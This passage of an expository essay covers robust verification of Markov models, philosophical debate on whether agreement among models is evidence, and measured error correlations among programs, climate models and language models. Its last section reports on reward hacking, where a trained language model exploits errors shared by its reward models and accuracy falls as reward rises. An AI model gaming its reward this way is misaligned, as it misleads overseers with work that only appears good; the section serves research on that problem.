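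This approach often works well for Markov chains, but the formulas for MDPs are usually too complicated to be practical, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024).

The main alternative is to divide the possible parameter values into regions and test each region as a whole. If the robot's p and q can vary separately, the full rectangle of values is inconclusive because it contains both good and bad robots. The algorithm first cuts the rectangle into quarters at p = 0.02 and q = 0.30. In three of the quarters, every robot has a risk of at most 9.1%, so 75% of the rectangle is safe after one round. The quarter with high p and low q is still inconclusive, so the algorithm cuts it again. The third round produces the first small rectangles in which every robot fails.

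The same trick makes the interval method work in the wind example if we treat winds below and above w = 0.5 separately. In the lighter half, p is at most 0.02 and q is at least 0.20, so the risk is at most 9.1%. In the stronger half, p is at most 0.03 and q is at least 0.30, which gives the same bound. Each half passes as an interval model, so the whole class passes, even though the interval model for the full range of winds failed. Splitting the range helps because a box drawn around a short piece of a line contains few robots outside the class. The leading methods for proving that no bad parameter value exists use interval Markov chains in this way, and refine the regions when the first answer is too crude.

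Some values near the border always remain undecided. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) shows the result as a map with a safe area, an unsafe area and a thin undecided strip between them. The user can set in advance the largest share of the total volume that this strip may occupy, and *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) explains that the splitting is guaranteed to reach that limit eventually.

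How long this takes depends heavily on the number of parameters. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that, for a fixed number of parameters, polynomial time is enough to decide whether some parameter value gives a Markov chain at least a certain chance of reaching a state. With arbitrarily many parameters, this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is NP-hard but solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The compendium *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) records that the problem is just as hard for chains without loops.

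In practice, it is easier to find one bad value than to prove that there are none. A search can guess values, by sampling or by following the slope of the risk, and stop as soon as one guess fails. (Sampling can also support a statistical guarantee if the engineers know how likely the different values are.)

### One strategy for several environments

The standard methods for parametric MDPs assume that the strategy may depend on the parameters. They can show that for each wind, a good strategy exists, but a robot that can't measure the wind won't know which one to use. Finding one strategy that works for all the parameter values was still an open challenge for Andriushchenko and colleagues.

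In a multi-environment model, a single strategy has to work across all the environments, but the list of environments is finite. Suppose a robot has to choose between two roads. The left road is flooded in environment A and the right one in environment B, and the robot doesn't know which environment it is in. Each environment has a strategy that always succeeds, but that strategy always fails in the other environment. The best the robot can do is toss a coin, which gives it a 50% chance of success in both.

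Now add a beacon that flashes red 60% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. The longer the robot watches the beacon before setting off, the more likely it is to pick the right road. Its chance of success can get arbitrarily close to 100% but never reach it. Watching helps only because the environment stays the same. A rectangular model allows the environment to switch between the flashes and the journey, so the robot can't benefit from what it learned. The best strategies for rectangular models therefore don't need memory, while the best strategies for multi-environment models may have to depend on the whole history and use randomness.

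The finite list of environments makes some hard problems manageable. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the worst-case chance of success can get arbitrarily close to 100%, as it can with the beacon, for a broad family of goals in systems that run forever. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, and in polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. When the best achievable chance is lower, an algorithm can approximate it, although the memory needed may grow doubly exponentially. No algorithm can solve any of these problems in general for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the decision-maker sees only clues about the current state.

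A system can have both difficulties at once. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) suggests using the models of several experts as the environments, and looks for a strategy that maximizes the lowest expected reward. This requires the experts to use comparable scales, since one who assigns unusually large rewards could bias the result. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) also judges a strategy by its worst environment, and emphasizes that the environments themselves have no probabilities, so nobody has to decide how likely each expert is to be right. But a far-fetched environment on the list counts as much as a realistic one, and the result doesn't account for environments that nobody listed.

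### Goals that never end

Many requirements are more complicated than avoiding a collision. A delivery robot might have to keep returning to its charger for as long as it runs, without getting stuck. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements like this. To check one, a computer usually translates it into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress towards the goal, and runs the automaton alongside the model.

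Bahmani and colleagues showed in 2026 that this works for interval MDPs, but that the guarantee can depend on whether an interval includes zero. Suppose each attempt to reach the charger succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. A robot that keeps trying will return infinitely often with probability 1, whichever probabilities nature picks from that range. If the lower bound is 0, nature can pick 0 every time and keep the robot away forever.

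They call an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, nature can't remove any connection between states. The states from which the goal is certain or impossible are therefore the same as in an ordinary MDP, and the kind of automaton that works for ordinary MDPs works here too. Robust value iteration can then calculate the chance of reaching the good states. Unstable models are games against nature, and they need a kind of automaton that meets stricter conditions.

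The researchers tested two algorithms on models of a drone and a space shuttle. The largest drone model had 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions. One algorithm was robust value iteration, and the other starts with a guess at nature's choices, finds the best strategy against them, updates nature's choices against that strategy, and repeats. The second algorithm settled after about five rounds on a model with 1,600 states, but each round took longer than a round of value iteration, so the two had similar running times overall. The goal that the drone eventually reach its target and stay there without ever getting stuck was among the slowest to check.

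All of these test models were stable. Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data are naturally stable too, because every transition in the data gets a positive probability. But this has a downside. A transition that is possible in reality but never occurred in the data may not get an interval at all, and the proof then treats it as impossible. (How to get intervals from data, and how far to trust them, is a question for statistics.)

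Finding a strategy is harder when it must meet several goals at once. Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, consider a robot that should be both safe and fast, although more caution makes the journey longer. They prove that finding a strategy that meets several such targets is PSPACE-hard, and give an algorithm that approximates the best trade-offs.

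### Several agents

Real systems often contain several decision-makers, some of whom may be opponents. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* studies whether a group of agents can guarantee a goal whatever the others do, even when the model's probabilities are slightly wrong. In the river example, if the probabilities are exact, one company acting alone can guarantee a 50% chance that the water improves from normal to high quality in a single step. If every probability may be wrong by up to 0.05, the company can guarantee only 45%, so it cannot meet a requirement of 50%. The two companies together can still guarantee 95%.

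The paper assumes that each agent sees only part of the system and has limited memory, since the problem is undecidable with unlimited memory. If each probability can be wrong by a fixed amount, checking such a guarantee for the group is in NP, given a solver that answers any NP problem in one step. The same bound holds if the errors depend on a fixed number of parameters, but the best known bound for arbitrarily many parameters is much higher. Most of these results are upper limits on the difficulty, so faster methods may exist. The authors think it is still too early to implement some of the promising techniques for single-agent robust MDPs in multi-agent systems.

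### What the tools can handle

PRISM and Storm are widely used programs for checking probabilistic models. In PRISM, a user can write an interval, such as 0.85 to 0.95, in place of a single probability. PRISM then runs robust value iteration and reports the worst-case or best-case probability of reaching a state, or the worst-case or best-case expected reward, along with a strategy. It also accepts LTL goals that a finite run can satisfy, such as reaching one place and then another. Storm has basic support for intervals but is stronger on parametric models.

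The tools still had large gaps in 2024. Andriushchenko and colleagues wanted support for interval models with partial observation, for games with uncertain probabilities and for uncertainty sets other than intervals. They also found that the methods for proving a property over a whole parameter region scaled badly, and that most covered only expected rewards and the chance of reaching a state. Bahmani and colleagues wrote their own implementation for their 2026 experiments with longer-running goals.

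## What does agreement among a few models show?

Climate scientists and economists can rarely define a class of models precisely enough to prove anything about it, so they usually compare a few models. If the models all agree, most people feel more confident in the result, even if every model contains false assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins put the idea this way in 1966: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers have argued since then about whether this confidence is justified.

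### When agreement proves the result

If we know that one of several models is true, but not which one, and every one of them implies a result R, then R must be true. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gave this as the clear case in which agreement settles whether R is true. The philosopher James Woodward took up the argument in 2006 and, as Houkes and Vaesen report in *Robust!*, concluded that agreement justifies belief in R only if the models cover all the possibilities, which is practically unattainable.

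A proof for a class of models relies on the same argument, and coverage is the premise that one of the models is right. For the robot at the junction, the interval class could easily satisfy that premise, but it is much harder to believe that the real robot behaves exactly like M1, M2 or M3. When all the models are idealized, modellers often know that none of them is true.

Testing more models of the same kind doesn't solve this. Houkes and Vaesen give the example of weights joined by springs on a frictionless surface. A physicist could try springs of every strength and find that the weights always behave the same way, but this would be no reason to believe the surface is frictionless.

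The premise is easier to accept in a weaker form, which requires a model to be right about R but not true in every respect. Dethier points out in *The Unity of Robustness* that Newtonian physics and general relativity contradict each other, yet both give extremely accurate answers about a wide range of phenomena. So perhaps we only need to know that at least one model in the ensemble is reliable on the question at hand.

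We may not even be sure of that. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) imagines a detective who knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder. The others can only guess or lie. The detective questions people one by one, and each names the same suspect. Harris argues that each answer should make the detective more confident, because the witness is more likely to be among those who have answered.

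Some invented numbers show how fast the confidence grows. Suppose there are two suspects, the witness tells the truth, and everyone else tosses a coin. Let f be the chance that the detective has already questioned the witness. Unanimous answers then multiply the odds that the suspect is guilty (the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence) by

(1 + f)/(1 − f).

In a room of ten people, this factor is 3 after five matching answers and 19 after nine. After ten, f is 1 and the suspect is certainly guilty, which is Orzack and Sober's case. But in a room of a thousand people, five matching answers multiply the odds by only 1.01. Harris notes that this defense of agreement between models depends on knowing which models could be adequate and how well the ensemble samples them. Nobody knows how many models could be adequate for the climate or the economy.

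### Models as fallible instruments

Another approach treats each model as an imperfect test of R. Suppose five models each give R with probability 0.9 if R is true and 0.3 if R is false. Each model that gives R multiplies the odds of R by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the models err independently and all five give R, together they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. Someone who started with even odds would then be more than 99% sure of R.

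Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared idealization forces R in all five models, whether or not R is true. The probability that all five give R is then

- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.672 if R is true, and
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵ = 0.202 if R is false.

The factor drops from 243 to 3.3, and someone who started with even odds ends up only 77% sure. Adding more models doesn't help much:

| Number of models, all giving R | Factor if errors are independent | Factor with a 20% chance of forcing |
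|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2.4 |

The factor can never exceed 5, however many models agree and however good they are, because the models all agree on R at least 20% of the time when R is false and at most 100% of the time when it is true.

The factor falls after the third model because good models make mistakes too. If R is true and nothing forces the result, ten models will all give R only 35% of the time, because at least one will usually get it wrong. Perfect agreement among ten models is therefore some evidence that the idealization is forcing the result. If we start with even odds on R, the probability of this rises from 20% to 40% after three models agree and 59% after ten. As still more models agree, the factor falls towards 1, and their agreement is almost no evidence about R.

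This also means that a dissenting model can strengthen the case for R. If nine models give R and the tenth doesn't, the idealization can't be forcing R in all of them. The nine then multiply the odds by 3⁹ and the dissenter divides them by 7, which leaves a factor of about 2,800. (Real idealizations may push models towards a result without forcing it, so dissent is rarely this informative.)

Dethier works with a general formula for combining two pieces of evidence. If two models both give R, the odds of R go up by

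(S if R is true)/(S if R is false) × (factor for model 1) × (factor for model 2).

S is the probability that both models give R, divided by what that probability would be if their results were independent. In the example, S is 1.00 if R is true. If R is false, S is 1.40, because most false agreement comes from the shared idealization. Each model alone multiplies the odds by 2.1. The correction lowers the combined factor for two models from 4.4 to 3.1.

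The formula is the same whether the evidence comes from a model or an experiment. Dethier concludes that agreement between models can support a claim about the world in the same way as agreement between experiments. Some critics object that models share idealizations. Dethier answers that experiments can also share a faulty instrument, and that the same formula covers both cases.

Dethier also distinguishes raising the probability of R from making R probable. Five models that together multiply the odds of R by 3.3 support it, but if its probability was 1% before, it is now only about 3%.

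In practice, Dethier expects agreement between models to be weaker evidence than agreement between experiments. The more scientists know about something, the harder it is to build a new model that fits all of it, whereas the same knowledge helps them to invent new ways of measuring. So they tend to compare models on subjects they understand poorly, where each model is weak evidence in the first place. Nor can they easily put numbers into the formula. To find S for a claim about the climate in 2100, they would need to know how often their models agree on such claims when the claims are false. (They can measure how closely the models' errors match where observations exist, but that is a different set of questions.)

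### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Models can fail together even if the people who build them never communicate. A clear example comes from software reliability, where engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions will rarely fail at the same time. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why this works less well than one might expect.

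Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let Θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a given input, so that Θ varies from one input to another. If two teams work separately, both of their versions fail on that input with probability Θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is E[Θ²], where E stands for the average. If failures were independent overall, it would be (E[Θ])². The difference between these is the variance of Θ, which can't be negative, so

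E[Θ²] ≥ (E[Θ])².

The two are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million we would expect if their failures were independent. When the first version fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

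For scientific models, the inputs correspond to questions. If clouds are hard for everyone to model, models from separate institutes will tend to be wrong about the same things, so the institutes' separate work doesn't justify multiplying the odds by 3 for each model.

Using different methods can help. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, they would never fail together if the 1% of inputs that are hard for one method didn't overlap with the 1% that are hard for the other.

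### Changing one assumption at a time

The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni proposed a more modest role for agreement in 2010. As Houkes and colleagues explain, the three distinguish a model's substantial assumptions, which describe the causes at work and have some evidence behind them, from its tractability assumptions, which mainly make the mathematics manageable. If a modeller replaces a tractability assumption and still gets R, R did not depend on that assumption. This is a reason to trust R more if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic.

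Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, a paper due to appear in 2026, illustrates this with a well-known model of predators and prey. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. The model is

dx/dt = ax − bxy and dy/dt = gxy − my.

Prey multiply at rate a until predators eat them, and predators die at rate m unless they find prey. The populations are in balance when x = m/g and y = a/b. Now add a poison that kills both species at an extra rate e. The balance moves to

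x = (m + e)/g and y = (a − e)/b,

so the poison leaves more prey and fewer predators. This is called the Volterra principle.

The model assumes that prey can't hide, which is false of most real animals. Suppose instead that c of the prey are always in hiding, so the predators only ever meet x − c of them. The balance is now

x = c + (m + e)/g and y = (a − e)/b × (1 + cg/(m + e)).

More poison still means more prey and fewer predators, so the result didn't depend on the assumption that prey can't hide.

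According to Lehtinen, getting R again with a new combination of assumptions should make us more confident that R depends on the assumptions we kept. The most important of these is that predators live on prey. But both models also assume that the poison kills the two species at the same rate, and by Lehtinen's rule we should become more confident that R depends on that too. A modeller has to vary a shared idealization to tell it apart from a real cause.

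Kuorikoski and his colleagues had also required a form of independence, because two tractability assumptions might introduce the same error. They required that learning that R follows from the core of the model with one assumption not change how likely it seems that R follows with another. Harris objected in 2021 that this is implausible because the core is the same in both cases, so if R follows with one assumption, we should expect it to follow with another.

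*Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts this objection but argues that the benefit doesn't require independence. Suppose a modeller thought there was a 30% chance that the Volterra principle came from the assumption that prey can't hide. After the second derivation, that chance is zero, however predictable the outcome was. But high confidence in the result requires every assumption in the models to be either true or shown to be irrelevant.

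The paper's example comes from economic geography. Economists often assume that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg, and they can replace this with a cost that rises linearly with distance. If the result stays the same, it doesn't depend on which of the two formulas is used. But it might still depend on the assumption they share, that transport is more expensive over longer distances. That assumption is plausible, but if two formulas shared a false one, their agreement could be worthless as evidence.

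Lehtinen reports a more basic objection, made by McLoone, Orzack and Sober in 2025. They argued that whether a model implies R is a matter of pure logic, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the derivation. Lehtinen replies that real modellers aren't perfect reasoners, and often don't know what their assumptions imply until they work it out. This seems right, but a derivation only strengthens the link between the core assumptions and R, and it takes empirical evidence to show that the core assumptions are true.

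Replacing just one assumption can also be difficult. In Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, a modeller can easily change where people start. But Lisciandra (2016), in *Robustness analysis and tractability in modeling*, argues that the simplifying assumptions in more complex models are so closely connected to the mathematics that changing one often alters the whole structure. If the result then changes, it is hard to say why. Lisciandra also distinguishes this kind of test from making a model more realistic. A model with a more realistic assumption deserves more trust for that reason, whether or not its result agrees with the old model's.

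### Ruling out other explanations

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach argued in 2018 that agreement supports a hypothesis when each new result rules out a rival explanation of the earlier ones. His example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in water. When Robert Brown saw pollen grains jitter in 1827, one possible explanation was that pollen could move itself. Observing more pollen could not have ruled this out, but observing inorganic grains did, because they jittered too. That left Einstein's explanation, that water molecules were hitting the grains.

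On Schupbach's account, the new result should be almost certain if the favoured hypothesis is true, and almost certain not to occur if the rival is true. Lehtinen objects that modellers could be that sure of the result only if the change to the model already seemed trivial.

A weaker test can still be useful. In the earlier example of five models with a 20% chance of a shared idealization that forces R, five more models that make the same idealization would reduce the factor from 3.3 to 2.4. A single model that avoids the idealization, and errs independently of the others, would raise the factor to 10 if it also gave R.

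Harris argues that Schupbach's account doesn't work for models that make incompatible assumptions. Water molecules can explain why grains move, but a fact about the climate can't by itself explain why a computer program produces a certain number. The explanation would also have to include that the models are reliable on the question, for the right reasons.

Harris considers two climate models that represent clouds differently but agree that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2 °C. If a scientist believes that at most one of the two ways of representing clouds can be reliable for the right reasons, then the models can't both be reliable, and their reliability can't explain the agreement. If the scientist instead believes that the difference doesn't matter, then the models were bound to agree, and adding the second one ruled out nothing. Harris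 adds that a scientist who is unsure which is the case is no better off, since Schupbach's conditions fail either way.

This last step seems too quick. To an unsure scientist, the difference might not matter and both models might be reliable, or the first result might have come from the way the first model represents clouds. The second model's agreement is then evidence against the latter possibility, but it gives no reason to trust the assumptions that both models share.

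Real climate models differ in many ways at once, including their resolution and the processes they represent, so it is hard to say which rival explanation their agreement has ruled out. Harris credits this point to the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin.

### Dividing up the possibilities

Gareth Fuller and Armin Schulz argued in 2021 that modellers don't always have to remove their idealizations. Agreement among models can support a result if their idealizations together cover the possibilities. If the core of a model implies a result R when some assumption A is true, and also when A is false, then the core alone implies R, and it no longer matters that A is an idealization. This is Orzack and Sober's argument applied to a single assumption, and it doesn't require any one model to be true in every respect.

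But two concrete models seldom divide up the possibilities in this way. If no prey hide in one model and exactly 100 hide in the other, neither covers a forest where 50 do. The formulas for the Volterra principle hold for any value of c, so they cover every fixed number of hidden prey. They don't cover prey that hide more often when predators are common, because c would then change with y.

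## How independent are real models of one another?

Agreement among models is stronger evidence when they rarely make the same mistakes. Researchers in several fields have measured how often models share mistakes. The clearest results come from software, because researchers can run a program and compare its answer with the correct one.

### Programs written separately

Some safety-critical systems use N-version programming, which means running several separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

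Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

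Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. The gap is about 100 standard deviations. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

All the students worked from one specification and wrote in one language, Pascal. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities and they had rewritten it. The teaching at one university was not the cause either, since the common faults they had analysed all appeared at both universities. Some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others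 forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts this pattern.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three former students blamed the result on casual methods. In their own experiment at UCLA, with six programs in six languages, only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA team had not reported how often this happened. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left little room for the programs to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, reported in *An experimental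 evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, led to the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's, and one of their critics was on its team. These programs clearly did not fail independently, although all of them were small and written by students.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to how programmers work would do little to prevent correlated failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tried a larger change and replaced the students with AI systems that write code. They combined 23 language models, run through five different agent systems, with three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. Here are the two experiments side by side, each with a million tests:

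| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

If failures had been independent, three voting programs would have failed about once in a million tests in the first experiment, and less often in the second.

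Varying the language and the agent did not remove the problem. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The first circle can be much larger when the points form a long, thin triangle.

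Voting helped, but mainly against mistakes that few programs made. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed on an average of about 416 tests and never on more than 419, so they were probably all failing on the same cluster of inputs. One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, also makes voting look better by comparison. Without it, the average for a single program drops from 387 failures to 173.

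Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When a single model wrote all the programs, the share fell below 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

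Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the levels of reliability the most critical systems need. Aviation regulators, for example, want such systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years.

### Two dozen climate models

Researchers have no reference program for the climate of 2100, but they can compare the errors that climate models make when simulating the recent past. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, used these errors to estimate how many independent models a collection of 24 is equivalent to.

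They looked at 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, averaged over 1979 to 1999. For each model and quantity, they mapped the model's errors by subtracting the observed value from the simulated one at every point on a grid. If two maps look alike, the two models are wrong in the same places and in the same direction.

Many of the maps did look alike. For winter rainfall, the correlation between a single model's map and the average map of all 24 ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. Pennell and Reichler removed this common pattern from every map, so that they could look for similarities beyond it. They then put the correlations between the remaining maps into a matrix with eigenvalues λ and calculated

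M_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

The eigenvalues add up to the number of models, M, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, the formula becomes

M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)r²).

Uncorrelated models therefore each count in full, and identical models together count as one. If r is 0.5, 24 models count as 3.6 uncorrelated ones, and adding more models cannot raise the count above 4.

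By this method, the 24 climate models counted as about 7.5 independent models, and a second method gave about 9. The first method gave only 3 to 4 when the common pattern was left in. This lower figure seems more relevant to what agreement can prove, because it reflects the errors that all the models share.

Some of the similarity comes from shared code. Climate centres borrow components from one another and often submit several versions of the same model. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how their temperature and rainfall varied, and found strong similarities between models from one institution or with versions of the same atmospheric component. Pennell and Reichler found nine closely correlated pairs of models, all from the same centre or sharing code. But when they dropped six models to break up such pairs, the effective number of models rose by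 less than 10%. They suggest that models also resemble one another because modellers choose similar resolutions, numerical methods and approximations for processes too small to simulate.

These estimates are rough, and the effective number of independent models ranged from about 3 to 15 depending on the quantity. They are also based on errors in simulating the average climate of the recent past, and some studies have found little connection between how well a model simulates average climate and how well it simulates trends. The same models could therefore be more or less independent in their projections for 2100.

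One response is to give similar models less weight, as Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015) proposed in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble*. Suppose three models project warming of 2, 2 and 4 °C, and the first two are near copies. A plain average gives 2.7 °C. If the two copies together count as one model, the average is 3 °C. This corrects for double counting, but no weighted average of these models can exceed 4 °C, even if the right answer is 5 °C.

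### The tropical Pacific

Recent temperatures in the tropical Pacific may be an example of this. Since about 1980, the western Pacific has warmed, while the eastern equatorial Pacific has warmed very little or cooled slightly. Most climate models simulate clear warming in the east over the same period, often more than in the west.

Climate scientists disagree about the reason. It could be internal variability, fluctuation in the climate without any outside cause. Winds and currents in the Pacific can drift one way for decades and then back. Modellers test this explanation by running one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Some of these runs produce trends like the observed one, but in most models such runs are rare. If internal variability is the explanation, the models could be right about the effect of greenhouse gases, and the real ocean has followed an unusual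 path.

The models could also be wrong. Cold water rises to the surface along the equator in the eastern Pacific, and in many models this cold strip is too cold and stretches too far west. That may distort how the region responds to greenhouse gases. The error may instead come from the models' inputs. For instance, the models use similar estimates of past air pollution, and most leave out the growing amount of meltwater from Antarctica. Several of these causes may contribute at once. More years of observations should help to separate them, since a random fluctuation ought eventually to reverse.

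### Language models

Language models are easier to study than climate models because there are hundreds of them and researchers can give them all the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

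Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we should expect more agreement than random guessing would produce. But agreement also depended on which models were compared. In the group of 71, being made by the same company raised the rate of agreement by about 2 percentage points. The rate rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, so the mistakes that better models still make are more alike.

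Some of the errors that models appear to share could come from a faulty answer key, because accurate models that agree on the right answer would all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in 15 small models that estimated numerical quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, but removing them changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.6 and 0.7 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different ones.

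Models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Training data is an obvious possible cause, because the companies all draw on much the same internet text. However, comparing finished models can't separate the effect of the data from that of similar training methods.

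Correlated errors make votes less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was often wrong because the models that erred usually chose the same wrong option. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 visual question-answering models from eight families are equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

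Votes among repeated answers from one model run into the same trouble. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the effective number of N votes as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6. (The climate formula has r² in place of ρ, because it measures how varied the error maps are, not how much averaging reduces the error. With a correlation of 0.3, it would give 4.9, so effective numbers from different studies aren't always comparable.) The study tried to lower ρ by telling each voter to use a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. It didn't help.

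Even an accurate average correlation can be misleading about how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each answer four equally likely questions. In one case, all three fail the first question, and a different model fails each of the others. In another case, none fails the first question, and a different pair fails each of the others. In both cases, every model fails half the questions and every pair fails together on a quarter of them, just as if failures were independent. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

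Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures how much it matters. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Neither voting nor any other method of choosing between the models' answers could therefore have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. Because there were only 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

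In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies on one mix of questions. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. Using models from several companies therefore reduced the correlation only slightly.

### When training exploits the shared errors

The questions so far were fixed in advance. Shared errors are a bigger problem when an optimizer searches for inputs that the models get wrong. This happens when developers train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores responses by how good people would probably find them. The first model learns to produce whatever scores well, including responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this reward hacking.

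An ensemble of reward models is a natural defence against reward hacking, since a response that one model scores too highly may be scored correctly by the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did reduce reward hacking. They worked better when each member was pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training) from a different random seed. Ensembles whose members differed only in the seed used for later fine-tuning did worse, though still better than a single reward model. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with separate pretraining, because all the reward models made similar errors.

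Later attempts have varied what the ensemble members share. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that use less compute because their members share one large network and have separate small output layers. It also reports a comparison in which ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small adjustments throughout the network than when members differed only in the output layer.

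To see why a larger ensemble may not be enough, write the score that judge i gives to a response as

score = quality + common error + judge i's own error.

Averaging over many judges shrinks the last term but does not reduce the common error. Suppose response A has a quality of 7 and every judge scores it correctly, while response B has a quality of 4 but every judge overrates it by 5 points because it sounds confident. B wins by 9 to 7, however many judges there are. Taking the lowest score instead of the average gives the same result. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that a common error can change the choice only if it favours some responses to a prompt over others.

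In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using the combined judgments of several evaluator models as its reward. The model's answers became more accurate at first. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse in accuracy.

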